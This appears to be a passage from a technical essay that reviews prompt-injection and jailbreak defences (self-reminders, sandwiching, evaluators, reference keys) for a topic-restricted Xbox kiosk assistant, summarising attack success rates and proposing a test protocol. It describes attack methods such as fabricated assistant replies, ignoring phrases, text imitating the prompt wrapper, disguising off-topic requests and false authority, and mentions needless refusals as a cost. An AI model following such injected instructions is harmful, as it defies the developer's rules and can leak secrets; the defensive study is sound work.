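The reminder did much worse when the attack included a made-up reply from the assistant. Xie and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from the Enron dataset, a public collection of the failed energy company's messages. They used 100 addresses at the company's own domain, which they call frequent, and 100 others, which they call infrequent. They tested a direct request, a jailbreak followed by the request, and a multi-step attack that also contained a made-up reply in which ChatGPT accepted the jailbreak.

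The table shows how often ChatGPT gave an email address, whether or not it was the right one.

| Attack | Frequent, without reminder (%) | Frequent, with reminder (%) | Infrequent, without reminder (%) | Infrequent, with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Jailbreak | 62.6 | 21.0 | 49.4 | 11.6 |
| Multi-step | 93.2 | 80.0 | 88.6 | 78.6 |

Many of the addresses were wrong. In the multi-step attack on frequent addresses, ChatGPT gave the correct address 56.0% of the time without the reminder and 46.4% with it.

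Xie and colleagues think the made-up acceptance weakens the reminder. If so, the result is a bad sign for the kiosk, where gradual persuasion fills the context with real replies from the assistant. After the model has discussed food for three turns, it has its own replies as an example to follow, as well as the developer's rule. The two attacks differ, though, because a kiosk visitor can't write the assistant's turns and has to get the assistant to take each step.

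### Effects on ordinary answers

Xie and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with and without the reminder on 12 standard language tests, including summarising, translating and answering questions. On eight of them, the score changed by less than one point. The largest loss was on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%. The reminder seems to have made the model more cautious, so it chose the neutral answer more often. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, its F1 score rose from 79.88 to 82.64.

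The reminder also made answers longer. When no answer format was required, ChatGPT gave more reasons for its answers and added unhelpful statements about being a responsible AI. An Xbox assistant with a similar habit might begin every reply by saying that it can only help with Xbox. This would irritate kiosk users and conflict with the instruction to be concise.

None of the 12 tests measured needless refusals. They are ordinary language tasks that the model has no reason to refuse, even with a safety reminder, so good scores on them don't show whether the model would refuse a harmless request that looks suspicious.

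### The kiosk test

Chan and colleagues repeated their four attacks five times each with the kiosk reminder in place, and the assistant gave no off-topic answer in any of the 20 attempts. The self-reminder is the only one of their three defences that they tested against all four attacks.

Five attempts per attack are too few to show that the reminder stops it reliably. If the DAN prompt still worked 19% of the time with a reminder, roughly the average for GPT-3.5 in Xie and colleagues' jailbreak tests, all five attempts would fail with probability 0.81⁵, or about 35%. The kiosk result is therefore compatible with a reminder that works no better than the one Xie and colleagues tested.

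It is also unclear what stopped the attacks. The reminder states the restriction twice, restates the role, and puts both next to the user's message. Chan and colleagues tested neither half of the reminder on its own. They also didn't compare it with a system message that repeats the restriction three times, which would have shown whether position matters or only repetition. They report no test of ordinary Xbox questions with the reminder on, so they would have missed any needless refusals.

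A developer can adapt the reminder to specific attacks, which Chan and colleagues count as a strength, and doing so takes no retraining. But each addition makes the reminder longer, and a reminder written against known attacks may do little against new ones.

### Does the reminder need something to remind the model of?

The reminder helped Vicuna least, and Vicuna's maker had not emphasized safety in training it. Xie and colleagues say this fits their intuition that a reminder can only bring back values the model already has. GPT-3.5, for example, has learned to refuse requests for blackmail letters. A jailbreak suppresses that behaviour, and the reminder restores some of it.

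If this is right, the kiosk reminder should be weaker than the safety version. The rule "answer only Xbox questions" exists only in the context, and model makers don't train models to regard recipes as wrong. When an attack gets the model to ignore the rule, the model has no trained habit of refusing recipes.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because Vicuna differs from the other three models in more than its safety training, and one model isn't enough to determine which difference matters. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, tested the safety reminder on two more models without strong safety training, using 619 jailbreak prompts. The reminder lowered the attack success rate from 74.1% to 48.8% on Starling and from 79.7% to 64.4% on Zephyr, relative reductions of 34% and 19%. Zephyr's result is close to Vicuna's, while Starling benefited noticeably more.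 Starling also scored higher on a general test of chat ability, so it may have been better at following the reminder.

Other results are consistent with Xie and colleagues' explanation. In *SQL Injection Jailbreak*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a variant called Self-Reminder-Key to defend against the attack they study. They report that the defence works on models with strong safety training.

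Kim and Cho prefer a different defence, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own harmful replies. One round of this lowered the attack success rate to 2.0% on Starling and 5.3% on Zephyr. The comparison is biased towards their method because the same classifier selected replies for rewriting and judged the final result, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that reviewing a finished reply works better than giving a reminder beforehand. Like an evaluator, their method requires additional model calls.

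A reminder could also work without appealing to any value, because an instruction that a model reads just before it replies may have more influence than one it read 3,000 tokens earlier. If so, restating any task should help, even one with no moral content. Experiments on a closely related defence test this more directly.

### The sandwich defence

The sandwich defence was already in use against prompt injection in 2023. The software places the untrusted text after the developer's instruction, then restates the instruction. The kiosk reminder has the same structure, with the customer's message in the middle.

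Chen and colleagues compared their own defence in *Robustness via Referencing* with the sandwich. They also tested a plain warning, placed before the untrusted text, not to follow any instructions in it. The table shows the percentage of attacks in which three small open models answered a simple, unrelated question that the attacker had added to the text. This is close to the kiosk problem, since the question was harmless and answering it was wrong only because the developer had set another task.

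| Model | Attack | No defence | Sandwich | Warning before the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 48.1 | 25.5 | 33.7 |
| | With an ignoring phrase | 65.4 | 37.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question only | 47.1 | 28.4 | 38.0 |
| | With an ignoring phrase | 65.9 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | Question only | 50.5 | 26.4 | 58.2 |
| | With an ignoring phrase | 64.4 | 35.6 | 74.0 |

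Restating the task cut the attacks' success rate by 36% to 48% in every row, so a reminder can have an effect without appealing to a moral value. But at least a quarter of the attacks still worked, so the kiosk's 20 out of 20 seems an optimistic guide to how well a topic reminder works on a weak model.

The warning did worse than the sandwich in all six rows, and on Qwen2 it made the attacks more successful. Perhaps warning the model about instructions in the text draws its attention to them, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The defences differ in both wording and position, so the comparison can't show whether the sandwich does better because it comes last or because it names the task. The practical lesson for developers is that a reminder should state what the assistant is supposed to do, as the kiosk version does, and not only what to disregard.

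Both defences worked better on larger models. In the next test, the attacker hid instructions in the background text for 900 questions to get phishing links, advertisements or propaganda into the answers. The combined attack uses several techniques together, including a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and a false claim that it has already finished its original task.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Sandwich | Warning before the text |
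|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Instruction only | 19.2 | 8.9 | 11.0 |
| | With an ignoring phrase | 42.9 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| | Combined | 96.0 | 9.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction only | 28.6 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| | With an ignoring phrase | 40.2 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| | Combined | 98.3 | 16.2 | 41.4 |

On these two models, an ignoring phrase made the attack less likely to succeed once a defence was in place, perhaps because it made the hidden instruction easier to recognise as an attack. A developer's choice of defence can depend on which attacks they test. Someone who tried only the ignoring phrase on GPT-4.1 would have chosen the warning, which fails against the combined attack more than twice as often as the sandwich.

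The sandwich had little effect on accuracy when there were no attacks. Across three small models and three datasets, it lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point and sometimes raised it.

Chen and colleagues' own defence did much better than either. They divide the input into numbered lines and ask the model to cite the line number of each instruction it follows. Ordinary code then deletes every answer that doesn't belong to the developer's instruction. On GPT-4.1, no kind of attack succeeded more than 1.9% of the time. Like known-answer detection, this defence doesn't suit customers' messages, which are themselves instructions.

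The same difference limits how far the sandwich results apply to the kiosk, where the reminder has to make the assistant follow some of the customer's instructions and refuse others.

### Reminders combined with clear boundaries

Yi and colleagues tested reminders combined with two methods for showing the model where untrusted material begins and ends. One method moves the material into an earlier turn of the conversation, so the latest turn contains only the real instruction. The other gives the model worked examples of ignoring instructions in the material. With the reminder and the first method, the attack success rate fell from 31.0% to 20.6% on GPT-4 and from 26.2% to 18.4% on GPT-3.5. With the reminder and worked examples, the rate fell on three of the four models tested but rose slightly on the fourth, a version of Vicuna.

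They then removed the boundary and the reminder separately on GPT-3.5. Both changes made attacks more successful, but removing the boundary had the larger effect. On the kiosk, the boundary is between the developer's text and the visitor's, and the wrapper blurs it by putting both in one message. A visitor could exploit this with text that looks like the end of the wrapper, much as Gakh and Bahsi got past Rebuff's evaluator by imitating the layout of its prompt. In the instructions for their automated search, Xie and colleagues list unclear boundaries as a possible cause of failure and suggest putting the user's text on its own line or between markers.

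The length of the outside material may also matter, since Yi and colleagues suggest that strong models follow a reminder better when that material is short. On GPT-4, the reminder and separate turns together cut the success rate of attacks on programming questions from 28.6% to 1.0%, but on questions about long web articles only from 27.9% to 25.9%. Most kiosk messages are short, which is encouraging, although the tasks also differed in ways other than length.

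Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna models to ignore instructions in outside material, and about 0.5% of attacks succeeded against the best versions. Removing the reminder from this defense mattered less than removing the boundary markers and the training. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to ignore such instructions and no longer needed the reminder.

### Newer models and needless refusals

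Researchers still use the 2023 reminder as a baseline. *DoubtProbe* (2026) includes both the handwritten and the optimised version in a comparison on Qwen2.5-72B. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies the handwritten version to diffusion language models, which refine many parts of a reply at once instead of writing it token by token. It keeps the original wording, so models that aren't ChatGPT are instructed to be a responsible ChatGPT. This keeps the baseline faithful to the original paper but may weaken it, because the model has to take on another identity as well as behave responsibly. The robotic health attendant study replaced "ChatGPT" with "AI" to avoid this problem. A kiosk developer should likewise ensure that the reminder and the system message describe the same assistant.

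Topic reminders are less useful with current models. The strongest models in McCauley and colleagues' tests almost always obeyed the system message when a user asked directly for something it forbade, so a reminder could prevent very few such failures. A reminder might help a weaker model a great deal, but the developer should first try firmer wording in the system message, which doesn't need repeating with every message. For a strong model, the better reason to add a reminder is to guard against gradual persuasion, which those tests didn't cover.

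Whether a reminder makes the assistant refuse honest customers needs its own test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) has a suitable design. It applies the reminder to the 17 models that had broken the safety rules in more than 80% of the original tests, and measures how often each model complies with a harmful instruction and refuses a harmless one, with and without the reminder. But this selection leaves out the more cautious models, in which a reminder is more likely to cause needless refusals.

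For the Xbox assistant, the harmless set should contain questions near the edge of the topic. A customer may ask whether a particular television supports the console's highest frame rate, why the home router keeps dropping the connection, or how to cancel a streaming subscription bought through the console. A helpful employee would answer all three, but an assistant that has just been given the instruction twice not to discuss anything unrelated to Xbox may refuse. The developer can run a hundred such questions with and without the reminder and count the refusals. If the reminder increases them, a better version would describe what counts as related instead of only forbidding the rest.

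### What the reminder costs

A self-reminder needs no second model or extra call, but it adds text, which Chan and colleagues list as its limitation. The total amount of added text depends on whether old reminders stay in the conversation history, which they don't discuss.

Let r be the length of both halves in tokens, and n the number of user messages in the conversation. If the software saves each message with its reminder, the model reads one reminder at the first turn, two at the second and n at the last. The extra input over the whole conversation is

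r + 2r + 3r + … + nr = r × n(n + 1) / 2

If the software removes each reminder after the assistant has replied, the model reads only one per turn, and the extra input is

r × n

The first total grows with the square of n, so doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples that total. The second grows in proportion to n.

The kiosk reminder has 51 words, or roughly 60 tokens. Suppose a customer's message takes 50 tokens and the reply 100. The table shows the total input over a conversation, leaving out the system message.

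| Messages | Input without reminders | Extra if reminders stay | Extra if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,750 | 900 | 300 |
| 20 | 29,500 | 12,600 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 119,000 | 49,200 | 2,400 |

The total conversation text the model processes also grows with the square of n, because the model rereads the conversation at every turn. Reminders that stay in the conversation therefore add a fairly constant share, about 43% after 20 messages and 41% after 40. Reminders that the software removes add 4% after 20 messages and 2% after 40.

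Old reminders also take up room in the context. In the earlier kiosk example, keeping them would reduce the GPT-3.5 Turbo history from about 25 exchanges to about 18. The software would delete a customer's earlier messages sooner, perhaps including the one where they said which console they own.

Self-reminders can add more tokens for agents, which work through many steps on their own. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, describes a defence that adds a 14-word reminder, or about 20 tokens, after every observation, such as the contents of a file or the output of a program. Over 100 steps, this would add a total of 101,000 input tokens if every copy stayed in the history and 2,000 if only the newest did. However, observations are often much longer than a customer's question, so the reminders may be a small share of the total.

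A developer can easily keep old reminders from accumulating by saving the user's message as typed and adding the reminder only to the copy sent to the model. But a developer might easily write the program to add the reminder before saving the message, which keeps every reminder in the conversation history. Neither Xie and colleagues' work nor the kiosk study tested whether old reminders give any extra protection. A developer who suspects that they do can run the same multi-turn attacks with and without them before paying to keep them.

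## What tests against known attacks can and cannot show

Chan and colleagues tested six of the twelve possible combinations of three defences and four attack variants on their kiosk assistant, with five attempts in each test. The table shows how many attempts each defence detected or stopped.

| | Ignoring phrase | Role-play | Follow-up pressure | Payload splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference key | not tested | 5 of 5 | not tested | not tested |
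| LLM evaluator | 5 of 5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Self-reminder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

All 30 attempts used the same assistant model, and Chan and colleagues report no false positive rate for any of the defences. They still conclude that the mechanisms accurately identify and counteract attacks, and say fields such as healthcare and finance could benefit.

Their definition of "Success" is contradictory. This matters little for the six defended tests, because they also state that the defences worked on all five attempts, but it is unclear how many attacks worked in the four tests without a defence.

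Those four tests are part of the baseline, so their results affect how strong the evidence is. Suppose all five undefended attempts worked and none of the five with the reminder did. A reminder with no effect would produce that split by chance only once in 252 times, so the result would be good evidence that the reminder does something. If only one undefended attempt worked and none with the reminder did, a reminder with no effect would produce that result half the time.

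### How little five attempts can rule out

Let p be the probability that a defence stops an attack, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The defence then stops five in a row with probability p⁵. A two-sided 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is the value of p for which

p⁵ = 0.025, or p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a defence that fails more than half the time. (The 55% given earlier for the reference key is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% at one end.) Pooling the self-reminder's 20 attempts raises the lower limit to about 83%, but that assumes the reminder works equally well against all four attacks, and whether it does is one of the things to test.

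The same reasoning shows how many attempts a developer needs. A defence that misses 5% of attacks gets through n attempts without a miss with probability 0.95ⁿ. To put the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So the developer needs 59 attempts without a miss, or 93 attempts if there is one miss. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 attempts without a miss.

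The same rule applies to harmless messages. A detector must process 299 of them without a false alarm before the developer can conclude that its false positive rate is below 1%.

### Why repeating a prompt doesn't sample future attacks

The calculation above assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the attacks the assistant will face. Five runs of the same prompt don't meet this assumption, because they differ only in the random choice of tokens. They measure how consistently the defence handles that prompt.

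Suppose visitors use 100 different attack prompts, and a reminder always stops 60 of them and never stops the other 40. A tester who picks one prompt at random and runs it five times has a 60% chance of a perfect score. Running it 500 times wouldn't change that chance or reveal anything about the other 99 prompts.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt, n runs are worth about

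n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. Five runs are worth five if ρ is 0, about 1.7 if ρ is 0.5, and only one if ρ is 1.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes a test of repeated attacks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. Its staff tried to make agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful script. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success in every case, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough. The attacks evidently kept failing in some cases and succeeded quickly in others. Repeating a prompt is still worthwhile because it shows how much a persistent attacker gains by trying again.

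Using 59 different prompts from a public website would be better, but it would sample only that website. Attackers notice which prompts have stopped working and write new ones, and no one can randomly sample those in advance.

Old attacks are also a poor test of other models. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks by one language model on another and replayed them. The replayed attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the original target but in only 11.8% on two other models. A developer who tests a new model with prompts that broke an old one may therefore overestimate its resistance to attack. Relying on one benchmark can have a similar effect, since *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which do well on one often fail on others.

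### The 2024 SaTML competition

The SaTML contest, held in the same year as the kiosk study, was a much larger test. Each defence could have three parts: instructions in the system message, a Python program that filtered the replies, and an LLM that filtered them again. The assistants ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B, and each protected a six-character secret.

Attackers could adapt, because a reconnaissance phase let them send as many messages as they liked to every defence, with practice secrets in place of the real one. In the scored phase, the secret was fixed, and each team lost points for every new chat and had ten guesses per defence.

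Attackers broke every defence, although only 4% of their chats succeeded. The data that Debenedetti and colleagues published include 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence it tried, and the team got the secret in 610 of them, or 51%. For a developer worried about persistent attackers, the 51% figure is the relevant one, because it counts whether a team ever broke a defence, however many chats that took.

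Chats with several messages were over-represented among the successes. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, so it is approximate.

| Attacker's messages in the chat | Share of successful chats (%) | Share of unsuccessful chats (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8 | 82.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 9.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 4 to 7 | 12.6 | 4.1 | 11 |
| More than 7 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 6 |

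Chat length may not have caused the higher success rate, because attackers probably continued chats that were going well and abandoned hopeless ones. Even so, nearly a third of the successes came from chats with more than one message, which a test of single messages would leave out.

Both models are now old, and the contest tested only whether attackers could extract a six-character string. Filtering should have been easy, since the defenders knew exactly which string to look for. A filter for off-topic answers has to detect something much less well defined. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the most successful attackers had worked out how each defence operated, sometimes from the way its filter reacted. A developer who tests a filter should therefore check whether its refusals reveal how it works.

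### Attacks designed against a particular defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) is the most thorough study of adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Their attacks repeat four steps:

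1. Propose one or more attack texts.
2. Try them on the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use what they learned to propose better ones.

In the search version, a language model rewrites earlier attempts and a second model scores their progress from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The reinforcement learning version also improves the attacking model through training. The researchers used a third, gradient-based method on one defence, and held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

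The table covers the search attack on AgentDojo, a test environment in which an assistant uses simulated tools while a third party tries to hijack it through text. Each range gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across four models.

| Defence | Approach | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0–35 | 75–100 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 0–28 | 47–99 |
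| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 0–25 | 69–100 |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 0–31 | 81–94 |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 0–35 | 75–99 |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0–1 | 49–71 |
| Model Armor | Commercial detector | 0–33 | 56–90 |
| MELON | Second run with a dummy task | 0–23 | 71–95 |

PIGuard held up best, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

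The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search attack raised this to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training. DataSentinel had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case they tried, which fits the later finding that informed attackers could cut its detection rate to 1.5% or less. However, they tested it on only two tasks, and the original tests had already found a weakness on one of them, sentiment analysis.

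**The defence closest to the self-reminder.** Prompt Sandwiching is a version of the sandwich defence. Here are its results for each model.

| Model | Fixed attack, no defence (%) | Fixed attack, sandwich (%) | Adaptive attack, no defence (%) | Adaptive attack, sandwich (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 21 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 0 | 75 | 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
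| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5 | 4 | 96 | 99 |

The sandwich reduced the fixed attack's successes by almost a third on Gemini and Llama, a useful gain from repeating one request. It made hardly any difference against the adaptive attack. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 14.

Nasr and colleagues explain that many successful attacks presented the malicious request as a step towards completing the user's task. Repeating the task does not expose such an attack. The kiosk reminder may have the same weakness, because a visitor can present a cooking question as a question about an Xbox game. But the kiosk reminder wraps a user's message in the developer's rule, whereas the sandwich protects a user's request from a third party. The result is therefore a strong reason to doubt the kiosk reminder, but it does not measure how well the reminder works.

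**Every test needs a baseline.** The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested only that attack on that model would have given a perfect score even to a defence that did nothing. *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly reports that a fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help. The search attack received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a kiosk visitor would never see, and a scenario counted as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked. A rate of 95% therefore means that an attacker with these resources can nearly always find a query that works, not that 95% of a visitor's messages would succeed. The researchers say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break.

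Still, a visitor could easily send 14 queries, and people can be better than software at such attacks. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contest's participants together succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Weaker adaptive attacks produce smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive success rates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. A low success rate in an adaptive test may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is poor.

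Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI staff wrote new attacks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without automated optimisation, using one set of tasks to develop them and another to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. In a later public contest that CAISI helped to analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

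### One message or fifteen rounds

Jain and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from more rounds. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, including a support-ticket assistant and a reviewer of expense claims. An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The defending model starts fresh each round. Three models played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

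| Defending model | Broken in round 1 (%) | Broken within 15 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 16.8 |

A test that stopped after one message would have found almost no successful attacks. Attack success was still rising at round 15, so the right-hand column doesn't show the maximum.

Some of the increase could come from having more tries, not from learning. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in three scenarios, with 15 attempts in both conditions. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that couldn't see them succeeded in none. A fixed list of 15 prompts resembles an attacker that can't see its earlier attempts or the replies.

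This setting matches a kiosk visitor who presses "start again" after every refusal. Session isolation protects the next customer, but it also gives the attacker a clean start. In another comparison, the attack success rate was 57.4% when the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds and 31.5% when it did. When Jain and colleagues rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate was 14.8%. A record of failed attacks may help a model recognise the next one, but in the SaTML contest longer chats were associated with more successful attacks. The developer should test against both attackers who restart and attackers who continue the same chat.

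Averages over many scenarios can also mislead. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar totals, but in a larger follow-up, attackers got a previous user's password or session code out of Opus in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. Attacks that used false authority to get a paper accepted never succeeded against Opus but succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests. Adding a paragraph on which text to trust reduced successful attacks in the two false-authority scenarios from 23 of 90 to none, but the count in the password scenario stayed at 18 of 45. A self-reminder could be just as uneven, so researchers need to report its results separately for each family of attack.

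Fifteen rounds may still be too few. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an adaptive attacker try to extract three secrets from a system message, with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the defended assistants had fully failed. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if a single reply revealed all three secrets or nearly the whole message.

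| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching and an LLM classifier on the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system message | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priorities for system and user text | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt (sandwich) | 277 |
| Filter on the output | did not fail |

The sandwich defence lasted longest of the five that failed, withstanding more than 2,700 attacks. But the table appears to be based on one long run per defence, so luck may partly explain the ranking.

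The output filter's perfect record across 15,000 attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system message, and the scoring counted only literal matches as leaks, so a reply that translated or encoded the secrets could have passed both undetected. The researchers had also switched off Gemini's own safety filters, and several of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

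### What fixed tests are good for

A fixed list of attacks can prove that a defence fails, but not that it works. The list is still valuable as a cheap way to find failures, and a developer should fix a defence that public prompts can break before paying anyone to write new ones.

Tests that use a fixed list of attacks are also repeatable. An adaptive attacker produces different attacks in each run, so one of two equally good defences may look worse because its attacker happened to find a strong attack early. Testing both defences on the same prompts removes this source of chance.

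This makes fixed tests well suited to catching regressions, which are cases where a change breaks something that used to work. A developer may edit the system message or move to a new version of the model, and DPD blamed an update when its chatbot swore at a customer. Suppose that a developer runs 200 prompts before and after such a change. The result differs for 11 of them: ten that used to fail now succeed, and one that used to succeed now fails. If the change had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, and at least ten of the eleven would favour the attacker with probability

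(11 + 1) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.6%

The developer should look for a cause before releasing the new version. An adaptive test with only a few successes per run could easily miss a change of this size.

Many real attackers will also copy a prompt from the internet. Nasr and colleagues criticise classifiers but accept that classifiers block some unsophisticated attacks. Adaptive attacks also don't always include the strongest old ones. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed attack against weak defences, partly because the researchers required its text to differ from the known attacks they started from.

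### Combining defences

If no single defence is reliable, a developer may hope that several together will be. Suppose that two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the software blocks a message if either flags it. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first detector misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those. But an attack that resembles a harmless message may well get past both. If the second detector misses half of the attacks the first missed, 50 get through, and if it misses all of them, 100 do.

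Even if two detectors miss attacks independently on a test list, their combined miss rate may not hold in use, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If 10 attacks in 1,000 pass both detectors, an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly and share it. The 1% rate then reflects how much searching the attacker has to do more than how often later attacks will succeed. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks also got past combinations of detectors, although they give no separate rates.

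*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, since an attacker has to get past all of them at once. The experiment by Deep and colleagues offers some support. They combined all their defences except the output filter. In 5,000 attacks, 23 replies leaked something, but none contained a complete secret, whereas each of these defences had failed on its own in under 300 rounds. This test also had the weakness of literal scoring, but the combination clearly made the attacker's job harder.

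For the kiosk, a reference key and an evaluator that reads replies are a reasonable pair. The key may detect that the assistant has adopted a persona even if its answers stay on topic, and the evaluator may detect a recipe even if the assistant can still repeat its key. A self-reminder and an evaluator are more likely to fail together. If a visitor words a request for a recipe as a question about a game, the assistant may treat it as on topic despite the reminder, and the evaluator may accept the reply for the same reason.

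False alarms also add up, so two detectors that each flag 2% of harmless messages can together flag up to 4%. Treating a message as an attack only when both detectors flag it reduces false alarms, but then an attacker needs to fool only one of them.

### A test protocol for the three defences

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for defences that check an agent's actions. Its attacker knows the rules of the defence, and it measures usefulness and running costs alongside security. The same principles can be applied to a kiosk assistant:

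1. **Define success.** Before testing, write down what counts as an off-topic answer, a leak and a false alarm, and which results would stop the launch. Have people check a sample of the transcripts. When Jain and colleagues applied a broader definition to their saved replies, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152.
2. **Set the baselines.** Test the assistant with no defence, with firmer wording in the system message, with each defence alone, and with the combination the developer plans to use. Keep the model version and settings the same throughout.
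3. **Run a fixed list.** Use at least 59 different prompts for each of the four attack variants, or 236 in all, and leave out any that helped to design the defence. Run each prompt five times, and report how many prompts ever succeeded as well as the average.
4. **Run harmless conversations.** Use at least 299, including questions near the edge of the topic, pasted error logs, complaints about wrong answers and long conversations.
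5. **Let attackers adapt.** Tell both human testers and an automated attacker how the defence works, and let them see the replies. Allow long conversations as well as fresh starts. Set the number of tries in advance, and report how many it took to get the first success.
6. **Test the next customer.** After each successful attack, ask ordinary Xbox questions in the same conversation and in a new one, and compare the answers with those of an assistant that nobody has attacked.
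7. **Measure the cost.** Record the delay, the added tokens and the number of extra model calls.

Each defence also needs tests of its own:

| Defence | Additional tests |
|---|---|
| Reference key | Record whether the assistant is on task and whether it returns the key, to fill in all four possible outcomes. Include attackers who ask for the key first. |
| LLM evaluator | Give it the live conversation, never a manipulated system message written by the tester. Choose the threshold on one set of messages and measure results on another. Include attacks aimed at the evaluator itself. |
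| Self-reminder | Test each half alone, and compare both with a system message that repeats the rule as often. Include gradual persuasion and text that imitates the end of the wrapper. |

A developer with little money can start by running the fixed list and asking a few coworkers to spend an afternoon trying to break the assistant. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence try to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. The developer should add any attack that works to the fixed list, and can rerun the list whenever the model, system message, reminder or threshold changes.
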